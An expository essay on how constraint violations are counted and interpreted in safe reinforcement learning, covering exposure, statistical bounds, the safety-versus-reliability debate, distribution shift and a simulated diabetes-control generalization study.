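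Under these and some technical assumptions, every policy the algorithm tries has an expected cost within the limit, with high probability. That probability reflects randomness in learning, such as which models the algorithm happens to draw, and the guarantee limits only each policy's average cost. If the limit is 25 and the confidence is 99%, the algorithm could return policy A every time and satisfy the guarantee, even though every episode would contain a violation.

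A complete claim needs both the probability that training produces a good policy and the probability that the policy completes an episode without a violation. Suppose that training has a 95% chance of producing a policy whose violation-free probability is at least 0.9. The first episode of a newly trained robot is then violation-free with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. More test episodes can show whether this robot's policy meets the 0.9 threshold, but they can't change its violation-free probability.

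*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives two kinds of result. The first limits the chance of a violation in an episode for any policy that satisfies the modified constraint. The second gives a probability that every policy during training satisfies the constraint to within some margin. This probability falls with every update, so 95% confidence over 1,000 updates requires a failure probability of 0.00005 per update. The number of episodes needed per update also grows at least in proportion to the number of policy parameters, which is impractical for a neural network of any size. The paper acknowledges that its experiments used fewer episodes than the theory requires.

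### Exposure

A violation count means little without its exposure, the number of steps, episodes or dangerous situations it covers. Twenty-five unsafe steps are 2.5% of one 1,000-step episode but 0.025% of a hundred such episodes. The probability of violation-free operation also depends on how long the operation lasts. If episodes are independent and each is violation-free with probability 0.99, a run of 100 episodes is violation-free with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

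Steps and episodes measure how long a robot operated, which can differ from how often it had the chance to violate a constraint. Suppose one robot passes 50 hazards in an episode and enters five of them, while another passes five and enters two. The second robot has fewer violations, but it enters 40% of the hazards it passes, compared with 10% for the first. A robot that never moves passes no hazards, so its violation count is zero but its rate per hazard is undefined.

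Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, count dangerous situations for robot arms that follow written instructions in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. Most of their safety rules have a trigger. For example, once the robot grasps an object, it must hold it steadily until release, and once released, the object must settle without rolling or falling. They divide violations by the number of triggered events to separate what they call "per-opportunity unreliability" from how active the robot is. After a violation, the monitoring software resumes checking once the robot recovers, so it can record the same failure several times in an episode.

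The choice of denominator changes which problem looks worst. Collisions were the most common violation in the kitchen tasks, but per triggered event they were about as frequent as unstable releases, which had far fewer opportunities to occur. Violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest, so longer tasks are riskier than their extra length alone would explain.

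To convert a rate per opportunity into a rate per episode, we need to know the number of opportunities per episode. If an episode has ten triggers and the violation rate is 0.03 per trigger, it averages 0.3 violations, so at least 70% of episodes must be violation-free. With thirty triggers and a rate of 0.075, the average is 2.25, and every episode could contain a violation. If violations were independent, about 10% of these episodes would be violation-free.

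Huang and colleagues also compared safety with task success. On the tabletop benchmark, more successful policies had fewer violations per triggered event (correlation −0.99). On the kitchen benchmark the correlation was +0.66, and they conclude that the most capable policies there are the most prone to violations. The kitchen correlation is based on five policies and is not statistically significant. It is enough to show that task success doesn't reliably indicate safety, but not that more capable policies are more dangerous.

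Some of their triggers are less suitable as denominators. They list unintended contact as a triggering event, but a rate per contact gives a robot no credit for avoiding contact altogether. Cross-contamination, such as touching a clean bowl after raw food, had between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per triggered event because one contaminated gripper can break the rule repeatedly, and a rate above 1 can't be a probability.

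Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, use a simpler measure of exposure. They call an episode engaged once any part of the robot's arm touches an object relevant to the task, and they calculate the violation rate among engaged episodes only. The two rates are related by

violation rate = share of episodes engaged × violation rate when engaged.

They tested three general-purpose robot policies before and after additional training on safe demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. The table gives the results for 200 household tasks. Some entries are calculated from the others using this formula.

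| Policy | Episodes engaged | Violation rate, all episodes | Violation rate when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 22.3% → 17.5% | 54% → 21% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 16.7% → 23.8% | 30% → 25% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 16.8% → 37.3% | 51% → 42% |

The additional training made π0 and SmolVLA more dangerous as measured by the ordinary violation rate, but it made all three policies safer as measured by the engaged rate. SmolVLA originally looked safe in 83% of episodes, but in about four-fifths of those it never touched anything relevant. Both rates are correct. The ordinary rate, which more than doubled for SmolVLA, measures the risk to someone who shares a kitchen with the robot, while the engaged rate measures how safely the robot handles objects.

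Neither rate measures success at the task. After the additional training, π0.5 had no violations in 82.5% of all episodes, but it completed the task without a violation in only about 30%. The second figure is much closer to reliability in the engineering sense.

A policy also partly determines its own exposure to hazards. A robot that takes a wide route around hazards has fewer opportunities to enter one, so its violation rate per episode falls even if its rate per opportunity does not. This is a real gain in safety if the robot still reaches its goals, which a robot that stands still does not. For a robot with a fixed job, the probability of completing an episode without a violation is therefore the better final measure. The rate per opportunity is more useful for finding out why episodes fail, or for estimating how the robot would do in a job with more dangerous situations.

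### How many episodes a claim requires

A finished policy with no violations in its test episodes may still have a substantial probability of one. If that probability is p, the chance of n violation-free episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Test episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation |
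|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Observing 100 episodes without a violation therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, a violation rate of up to about 3% of episodes. A single violation in 100 raises that bound to about 4.7%. Counting the 100,000 steps in those episodes instead doesn't tighten the bound. Even if all the steps were independent, the bound would be 3 in 100,000 per step, or about 3% over an episode of 1,000 steps.

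The bound assumes that the episodes are independent, that they come from the conditions of interest, and that nobody chose the policy because of its test results. The last assumption is easy to break. A policy with a 3% chance of a violation per episode has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without one. If a researcher trains 20 such policies and tests each on 100 episodes, there is a 62% chance that at least one finishes with no violations. To support a claim about that policy, the researcher would have to test it again on new episodes.

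Small test sets affect tail measures even more. Hou and colleagues evaluated 175 trained policies on 20 episodes each and reported the average cost of the worst 5%. Five percent of 20 is one, so the figure is simply the cost of the single worst episode, as they acknowledge. Eighteen of the policies met the limit on average cost while their worst episode exceeded it. (The costs came from a formula that Hou and colleagues designed to produce occasional spikes, so the share may differ with Safety-Gymnasium's own costs.)

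The true number may well be higher, because 20 episodes often include no rare failures. Policy B would have no violations in 36% of such tests (0.95²⁰), and the measured constraint cost of its worst 5% of episodes would then be zero. Hou and colleagues generated the test episodes for every policy from the same 20 random seeds. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but the tests could miss a particular failure in every policy if none of those episodes starts in a situation that triggers it.

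Running more episodes is practical in a simulator. Showing a violation-free probability of 0.99 takes about 300 clean episodes, or 300,000 steps, which is 3% of the 10 million steps that Ray and colleagues used to train each agent with one of the simpler robots. Showing 0.999 takes about 3,000 episodes, or 30% of the training steps. Tests on real robots are slower but can still support modest claims. The humanoid in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained with δ = 0.1 and ten-second episodes. Twenty-nine clean episodes in a row, less than five minutes of operation, would support that figure with 95% confidence.

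## Whether constraint violations belong to safety or to reliability

The probability of a violation-free episode has the form of a reliability figure, but researchers who count violations call their field safe reinforcement learning and present the counts as safety measures. The label is older than Safety Gym and goes back to two lists of research problems, which classify safe exploration differently.

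### Where the safety label came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five problems that can lead to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior by machine learning systems. It groups them by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the reward). The objective may be right but take too many resources to check often. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong because of too little data, poor data or an inadequate model. Safe exploration is in this last group, along with robustness to distribution shift.

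"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. Experimenting with ways to mop is useful, but an experiment that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet is a failure of safe exploration. Knocking over a vase to finish sooner is a side effect, which the paper attributes to an objective that ignores the vase. Safety Gym also has vases, but in its level 2 Goal task hitting one has a cost. The designer has specified what the robot should avoid, so if the robot hits more vases than the limit allows, the fault is in the learning.

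Engineers ordinarily call a system unreliable if it doesn't do what its designer correctly specified. But the 2016 list has no category for reliability. All five problems count as safety problems because they can cause accidents.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) divides the problems differently. Each of its test environments has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that scores what the designer really wants. An environment poses a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but something makes the goal hard to achieve. The paper classes side effects as a specification problem and safe exploration as a robustness problem.

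Leike and colleagues' environment for safe exploration is an island that a robot must cross to reach a goal. The robot isn't waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. It observes its distance from the nearest water and should stay dry even while it is learning. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to reach the goal within a million training steps, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither could use the distance information. A high final return doesn't reveal those mistakes, so Leike and colleagues plotted the number of steps into the water separately.

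They also argued that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because an agent that overcomes them collects more reward. This is true of the island policies once training is finished, since a robot that breaks in the water never reaches the goal. It isn't true of Safety Gym, where a robot can drive through a hazard and still reach its goal. Ray and colleagues found that algorithms that ignored the costs earned high returns by taking unsafe actions. If the agent observes only the reward, Safety Gym poses a specification problem. It poses a robustness problem only if the cost counts as part of the agent's instructions.

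Both classifications are still in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) follows the 2016 list and groups safe exploration with distribution shift under undesirable behavior in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models on the gridworlds, follows the 2017 division and describes robustness problems as tests of whether performance holds up under perturbations. That description hardly fits the island gridworld, where nothing disturbs the robot and the danger comes from its own inexperience.

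The boundary between safety and reliability also shifted between 2016 and 2019. Amodei and colleagues listed optimizing worst-case performance and penalizing performance variance as methods for safe exploration. Chan and colleagues later used similar quantities to measure the reliability of reinforcement learning algorithms. Ray and colleagues rejected approaches to safety based only on the variance, risk or minimum of a single return, because such approaches conflate task performance with safety. In Safety Gym, only the costs are meant to measure safety.

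### The argument from hazards

Ray and colleagues defended this use of costs with an argument from systems safety, the branch of engineering that deals with preventing accidents. Set out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. Making a system safe means reducing or avoiding harm.
2. In practice, avoiding harm means keeping the system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm.
3. The costs in a constraint mark the hazards.
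4. Counting violations therefore measures how safe the system is.

For the first two steps they cite NASA's safety requirements and Marvin Rausand's book *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems* (2014), among others. They take the last step when they defend the cost rate, arguing that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened.

The second step does not distinguish danger from damage. Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The action is the same, but only the second is dangerous. A robot can likewise spend a long time in a hazardous state without harming anyone. In Safety Gym, entering a marked circle is a hazard in this sense and breaking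 a vase is a loss, but the count adds the two together. Counting hazards is still useful because it gives a warning before anyone is hurt, but the result is closer to a measure of risk than of harm.

Most criticism concerns the third step, because people write the cost functions and can leave things out. Amodei and colleagues note that it is easy to penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but that it may not be feasible to list everything else in a room that it could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. Safety Gym also has omissions, such as not penalizing the robot for hitting a pillar in the level 1 Push task. In Ray and colleagues' summary of the criticism, constraints only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, where people must still specify what they want. A violation count can't reveal a mistake in the cost function, because the count is computed from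 that function.

They have two replies. First, methods that learn a reward function from human judgments, such as by asking people which of two behaviors they prefer, can also learn a cost function. Second, they expect learned costs to transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. A reward for assembling widgets may be useless for assembling doodads, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. Amodei and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2016. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, and a penalty known to produce safe behavior in one task might be easier to approve for another.

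These replies describe how one might get a better cost function, but they don't show that the cost function in any existing benchmark is good. Ray and colleagues present the advantage in transfer as a conjecture, and they wrote all the costs in their experiments by hand. A learned cost function can also contain errors, which would carry over into every count based on it.

A constraint can also fail when it is transferred to a new setting. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Similarly, a rule against hitting people would still apply in a new task, but its implementation might no longer work. A cost that begins half a meter from a person could give a slow robot enough time to stop but a fast one too little.

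### Leveson's case for separating the two

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". If she is right, it seems that a measure of one is not a measure of the other, so violation counts, as measures of safety, would give no information about reliability.

The book defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The Mars Polar Lander illustrates reliability without safety, because it crashed during its descent even though every part met its requirements. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines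 too early.

A system can also be safe without being reliable. A fail-safe machine may break down often, but when it does, it ends up in a harmless state. Human operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable, yet some have prevented accidents by doing so.

Improving either safety or reliability can make the other worse. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be greater. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an aircraft carrier, which would have fewer accidents if only the most experienced pilots landed on it, slowly and in perfect weather, but could then no longer train crews for combat.

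The lander is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system as a whole failed in its mission and so was not reliable. It shows only that reliable parts can make up an unsafe system. Leveson anticipates this objection with the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while releasing toxic material. But the plant counts as reliable only because its requirements cover producing chemicals and not preventing toxic releases. In Leveson's terms, preventing those releases is a constraint, which limits the acceptable ways of carrying out the mission but is not part of the mission.

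A constrained Markov decision process has the same structure, with the reward representing the mission and the cost representing the constraint. On this view, a robot that drives through a hazard on its way to the goal has broken a safety constraint, but its reliability is unaffected. There is a reason for the distinction, since the surest way to satisfy a constraint is often not to operate the system at all, which can never accomplish its mission. The four-legged Doggo robots that kept their costs low but earned no reward are an example.

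Even with this distinction, a constraint violation can count as a reliability failure. Leveson's definition refers to specified requirements, and the column in Communications of the ACM recommends that engineers concentrate on writing safety-related requirements. Once engineers write a constraint as a requirement, violating it is a failure under that definition. The column also makes an exception for systems whose only goal is safety.

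Different properties also don't necessarily need different measures. Distance and time are different quantities, but at a constant speed a clock can measure both. Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of organizations by their accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. If an accident counts as a failure, these are also failure rates.

### The reliability of safety functions

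Engineers regularly measure the reliability of safety equipment. The main international standard for electrical or electronic safety equipment is IEC 61508, which covers safety functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, each function has two kinds of requirement. One states what the function does and comes from a hazard analysis. The other states how likely the function must be to work and comes from a risk assessment.

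The standard's term for this likelihood is safety integrity. According to Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, the standard defines it as the probability that a system performs its required safety functions satisfactorily for a stated time and under all the stated conditions. This is the engineering definition of reliability, restricted to safety functions. The standard has four levels of safety integrity, of which level 4 is the strictest.

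The standard's measure also depends on how often a function is needed. If the function operates continuously or is needed more than once a year, the standard limits how frequently it may fail dangerously. Otherwise, the standard limits the probability that the function fails when needed. Researchers who count violations use close counterparts of both measures, reporting violations per step or episode as well as violations per dangerous situation.

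Rausand's book, which Ray and colleagues cite for the link between harm and hazards, is about the reliability of systems that exist to prevent harm. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* takes its definitions from the international technical report *Reliability modelling and calculation of safety systems*. These titles and citations show that engineers see no contradiction in measuring the reliability of such systems, but they don't prove that a violation count measures reliability.

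Leveson distrusts the resulting probabilities. Leveson has examined hundreds of accident reports, and according to the column in Communications of the ACM, virtually every accident involved a system with a risk assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen. Most such assessments include only random hardware failures and assume that the failures are independent. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* makes clear that reliable safety functions are only one part of safety. For example, a valve that almost always closes on time does not help if the dangerous leak is somewhere else.

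Leveson attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. None of the hundreds of accidents in the column came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Learned policies, by contrast, often break requirements that the designer stated exactly, such as a cost limit. Violation counts detect this kind of error but miss errors in the requirements themselves, which on Leveson's evidence cause most accidents involving software.

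### Obeying the constraint as part of the job

The case for calling violations a matter of reliability starts from the engineering definition:

1. A system is reliable to the extent that it performs its required function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions.
2. Obeying the constraint is part of the robot's required function.
3. Each violation is therefore a failure.
4. The frequency of violations therefore measures how unreliable the robot is.

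A constrained Markov decision process supports the second step unusually well. It limits the cost but sets no minimum for the reward, so obeying the constraint is its only strict requirement, and it would be odd to leave that requirement out of an account of the robot's reliability. But without a minimum reward, the model doesn't define failure at the task. Anyone calculating the reliability of the whole robot must first add a definition, such as reaching no goals in an episode.

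The third step has a problem when the cost limit is above zero. If the designer allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a robot that takes 20 has done nothing forbidden. The only possible failure is then exceeding the limit, and a fixed policy can't do this more or less often, because its expected cost is either above 25 or not. Counting how many training runs produce a policy over the limit would measure the reliability of the training algorithm, not of the policy.

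One answer is that engineers tolerate some failures and still call them failures. According to IEEE's *Safety*, manufacturers of civil aircraft must show that catastrophic failures have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A crash within that allowance is still a failure. Similarly, the cost limit could be an acceptable failure rate, with each unsafe step counting as a failure. This works for collisions but not for battery drain, since a robot hasn't failed just by using some of its battery. So the third step holds only for some costs.

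A violation may also be beyond the robot's control. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes haven't failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. Safety Gym records a cost of 1 when one of its moving objects hits the robot, even if no policy could have moved the robot out of the way in time. Such a collision may be dangerous, but it isn't evidence of a defect in the policy. Violation counts don't distinguish avoidable from unavoidable violations, although comparing a policy with the best achievable one would give some idea of how many were avoidable.

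Violations during training raise a separate difficulty, because a robot that is still learning isn't yet in service. For example, the island robots' finished policies reached the goal, so their record in operation would be good, but a real robot would have been destroyed more than 100 times during training.

Leike and colleagues define safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. This suggests treating the learning algorithm as the system and the training run as the stated period. The algorithm's reliability would then be the probability that it completes a training run without a violation. Estimating this probability would require many complete runs and including all of them. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce the variance. That is defensible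 for showing what an algorithm can learn, but it would bias an estimate of reliability. The cost rate doesn't estimate this probability either, because it is an average over steps.

The argument from hazards applies to training without any such adjustment. A robot that hits someone while it is learning does as much harm as one that hits someone afterwards. If training happens around people, the cost rate therefore measures safety more directly than it measures reliability. In a simulator nobody is at risk, and the cost rate only indicates how dangerous the same training would be elsewhere.

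### Four robots

Suppose four robots each make 100 trips across a garden. Their job is to reach a goal without damaging any flower beds, and a map shows them where the beds are. An unsafe step is any step inside a bed that is on the map.

- The first robot stands still.
- The second reaches its goal on every trip by driving across the same flower bed, where it spends 20 steps.
- The third reaches its goal on 40 trips and gets stuck on the lawn on the other 60, without damaging anything.
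- The fourth reaches its goal on every trip and avoids every bed on the map, but the map omits one bed, which the robot drives over on 30 trips.

| Robot | Reaches goal | No recorded violation | Reaches goal with no recorded violation | No actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Crosses the same bed every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Often misses its goal | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
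| Obeys a wrong map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The share of trips with no recorded violation always measures the reliability of one function, staying out of the beds on the map. For the first three robots, it matches the share of trips with no actual damage, so it is also a good measure of their safety. It matches the share of fully successful trips only for the second and fourth. Someone who saw only the violation counts could not tell the robot that stands still from the one that reaches its goal on 40 trips, or either from a perfect robot.

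The argument from hazards gives the right answer for three of the robots but fails for the one with the wrong map. Learning the costs from people would help only if those people knew about the missing bed. Even the verdict on the robot that stands still depends on the setting. Doing nothing is safe in this garden and in the environments that Leike and colleagues built, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box may cause harm if it suddenly stops.

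Leveson's separation of safety from reliability fits the second and third robots well. The second always completes its mission and always does damage, while the third is harmless but completes its mission less than half the time. The second robot's violations still concern reliability, however, because its reliability at staying out of flower beds is zero. An engineer who had installed a safety function to keep it out would say that the function had failed on every trip.

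If obeying the constraint is part of the job, the relevant figure is the share of trips on which the robot reaches its goal with no recorded violation, and the second robot fails on every trip. If it only has to average no more than 25 unsafe steps, it succeeds on every trip, even though it ruins the flower bed each time. The second robot and the robot that stands still both behave with perfect consistency, so both would score 1 on the measure of consistent outcomes that Rabanser and colleagues use. The robot that reaches its goal on 40% of trips would score 0.04.

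The fourth robot's reliability depends on the definition of failure. Leveson defines failure as not meeting the specified requirements. If the map is part of those requirements, the robot is perfectly reliable but unsafe. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, so by their definition the robot fails on 30 trips and its reliability is 0.7. The recorded costs are zero under both definitions, so the owner would have to inspect the garden to find the damage.

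## Violation counts when the environment changes

The records of the four garden robots cover 100 trips across one garden. A robot that avoids every mapped bed on dry grass may slide into one after rain, even with the same policy. Violation counts from a benchmark have the same limitation, and how much it matters depends on what has changed since the count.

### New layouts and new conditions

Safety Gym randomizes its layouts, so a finished policy almost always faces one that it never met in training. But the floor, the robot, its sensors and the process that generates the layouts stay the same. A change in any of these between training and testing is a distribution shift, and Safety Gym's standard protocol doesn't include one. Ray and colleagues considered robustness to such shifts a key issue for safety, and noted that their tools make it easy to divide layouts into training and test sets.

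They also proposed two transfer problems for later research:

- The task stays the same but the safety requirements change. The question is how quickly the agent adapts. Researchers can study this with the existing environments, by training an agent at level 1 and moving it to level 2.
- The safety requirements stay the same but the task changes. The question is whether the agent still satisfies the constraint, since a neural network that learns a new task may lose what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting).

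In both problems the agent keeps learning after the move, so they test how well it adapts. They don't show how a finished policy behaves without further training, which is what someone planning to deploy one needs to know. In the Goal task, moving from level 1 to level 2 changes both the layout and the penalties, so either could explain a rise in cost.

It helps to separate four kinds of shift by their effect on a policy that has stopped learning:

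| What changes | Example | Effect on a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Narrower gaps between obstacles | It meets situations that were rare or absent in training |
| Dynamics | A wet floor or a heavier load | The same actions have different results |
| Observations | A dirty distance sensor | It chooses different actions in the same situation |
| What counts as unsafe | Hitting a vase begins to cost 1 | It behaves as before but gets a different score |

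A change in what counts as unsafe is the easiest to study. If the policy doesn't observe the cost and violations don't end the episode, researchers can recalculate the cost from recorded episodes. For example, recordings of the level 1 Goal task would show how often the robot hit the vase, which carries no cost in that task. For other kinds of change, researchers have to run the policy again in the new conditions.

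### The change in cost and the worst case

Let J_c(π, e) be the expected episodic cost of policy π in conditions e. The effect of a shift on a fixed policy is

change in cost = J_c(π, test) − J_c(π, training).

Whether a change in the environment pushes a policy over its cost limit depends on the policy's slack, which is the limit minus its average cost in training. If the limit is 25, a policy that averages 20 in training has a slack of 5, so an increase of 12 in the test takes it over the limit, to 32. Constrained training tends to leave little slack, since it doesn't reward an algorithm for going further below the limit. A policy that averages 24.9 complies in training, but an increase of just over 0.1 would break the limit.

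Cost can also fall because the agent performs its task worse. A robot whose wheels spin on ice may never reach a hazard, so its cost falls along with its return. Like violation counts in general, the change in cost means little without the change in return.

A designer who doesn't know the test conditions may still be able to list the plausible ones. A robust constrained Markov decision process requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. If U is the set of plausible conditions, the problem is to find the policy that

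maximizes the lowest J_r(π, e) over all e in U

subject to the highest J_c(π, e) over all e in U being at most d,

where J_r is the expected return. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) defines the problem this way, except that its constraint keeps a desirable quantity above a threshold instead of keeping a cost below one. The conditions that are worst for reward need not be the ones that are worst for cost. A slippery floor may send a robot into hazards, while a sticky one merely slows it down. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires several constraints to hold in the worst case and describes the whole area as relatively underexplored.

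Many of these methods assume that the worst case can differ at every step. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains this as "nature" choosing the most harmful physics separately for each state and action, which is called the rectangularity assumption. Under this assumption, a floor with fixed but unmeasured friction could be slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it tries to get away from a hazard. No real floor behaves like that, so a policy that prepares for it may be more cautious than necessary.

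A robust constraint also covers only the conditions in U, and it still limits an average in each of them. Policy A, which takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, would satisfy a robust constraint with a limit of 25 if it did so in all conditions.

### A general bound on the change

We can limit the change without listing any conditions. The policy produces one probability distribution over full episodes, including all states and actions, in training and another in the test. The total variation distance between the two distributions, D, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

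"The episode contains no unsafe step" is an event. The violation-free probability can therefore change by at most D.

For the expected cost, suppose that each step costs 0 or 1 by the same rule in both conditions, and let C be the cost of an episode with T steps. An episode with a cost of 3 reaches three thresholds: at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. Counting the thresholds that an episode reaches gives its cost, so averaging over episodes gives

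E[C] = P(C ≥ 1) + P(C ≥ 2) + … + P(C ≥ T).

Each of the T terms is the probability of an event and can change by at most D. Therefore

|change in violation-free probability| ≤ D

|change in expected cost| ≤ T × D.

With T = 1,000 and D = 0.01, if the probability of a violation-free episode is 0.99 in training, it is at least 0.98 in the test. An average cost of 20 could rise to 30, which would happen if 1% of episodes went from no unsafe steps to only unsafe steps. A small shift therefore weakens a guarantee about average cost much more than one about violation-free episodes.

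The bound is useful if someone knows how often conditions will differ from those in training. If a robot meets the training conditions in 99% of its episodes and unknown conditions in the other 1%, D is at most 0.01, whatever those conditions are.

For most shifts, however, D is impossible to find or too large to be useful. Small differences accumulate over a long episode. If the physics has up to a 0.1% chance of a different result at each step, the chance of at least one difference in 1,000 steps can reach 63%. D can then be as high as 0.63, and the bound allows the average cost to change by 630.

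In a simulator without random physics, even a trivial change can make D equal to 1. If friction falls by 1%, the robot ends up in a slightly different place after every movement, so none of the old episodes can recur exactly. The bound then allows any change in cost, even though the robot may stop only a millimeter later. The bound also saves no testing when the new conditions are unfamiliar, because estimating D requires episodes from those conditions, and anyone who has them can count the violations directly.

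### One patient in training, others in the test

Without a usable bound, the change in violations has to be measured experimentally. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured it for eight constrained algorithms in a simulation of diabetes care. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a meal or a dose of insulin to a patient. It observes glucose readings, recent insulin and meals, but not the traits that make patients respond differently, such as their sensitivity to insulin. Moving to a new patient therefore changes the dynamics in a way the agent cannot observe directly.

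The simulator has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each patient can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one, which makes nine groups. For each group, Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy on a single patient, for 5 million steps and with three random seeds. They then ran each policy on the other nine patients in its group without further training.

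The two reported clinical measures are time in range, which is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter, and a risk index, which combines the dangers of low and high glucose. A lower risk index is better.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
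| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points of time in range when moved from the training patients to unseen ones. With CPO, time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe control. All seven algorithms met both standards on the training patients but neither on the unseen ones.

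The exception, PCPO, had almost no gap and did slightly better on the unseen patients. But it kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for everyone, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to a failure in training. A small gap is therefore not a merit in itself, since a robot that never moves would also have no gap in any environment where standing still is safe.

These results are good evidence that safety on one patient doesn't carry over to others, but they don't show exactly how much of the decline comes from the change of patient. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven, so small errors had more time to build up in the test. But Kwon and colleagues also evaluated the policies on the training patients in seven-day episodes, so episode length alone cannot explain the gap.

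Some of the unseen patients may also be harder to treat than the training patients. If so, even a policy trained on those patients would do worse, and part of the gap would reflect difficulty rather than a failure to generalize. The size of the gap is also slightly uncertain. The paper's later results imply that PPO-Lagrangian averaged about 78% on unseen patients, not 75%, so its loss would be about 7 points instead of 10.

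The outcomes also differ from the cost that the algorithms trained on. That cost penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose and depends on how fast glucose is changing, with a limit of 100 per episode. Kwon and colleagues report that it correlates with the risk index, but the table doesn't show whether any policy exceeded the limit on unseen patients. For a patient, the clinical measures matter more. Time outside the range is also a familiar violation measure, since it is the fraction of unsafe steps if every step outside the range counts as unsafe.

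Training on one patient is a severe test because the agents have no chance to learn how patients differ, whereas Safety Gym's agents see a new layout in every episode. Kwon and colleagues chose the single-patient design because data on individual patients is scarce. Training on many patients might well narrow the gap.

### Filtering actions at test time

A shield is a separate program that checks a policy's actions before they take effect and blocks or discourages those that look dangerous. It can work with any policy and doesn't require retraining. Kwon and colleagues added one to all their policies. At each step, it works roughly as follows:

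1. If glucose is below 60, the shield promotes a snack and suppresses insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield leaves the policy alone, because predictions near the boundary had caused it to overreact.
3. If glucose is 80 or above, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and combines each with every possible meal size.
4. A learned model predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each combination. The model adapts to the patient by fitting recent readings.
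5. The shield penalizes any combination that is predicted to take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold. The thresholds are stricter than the clinical ones to allow for prediction errors.

The penalty makes an action at least 148 times less likely relative to the alternatives, but does not rule it out.

The next table shows how much the shield changed time in range, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1 with pump | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
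|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
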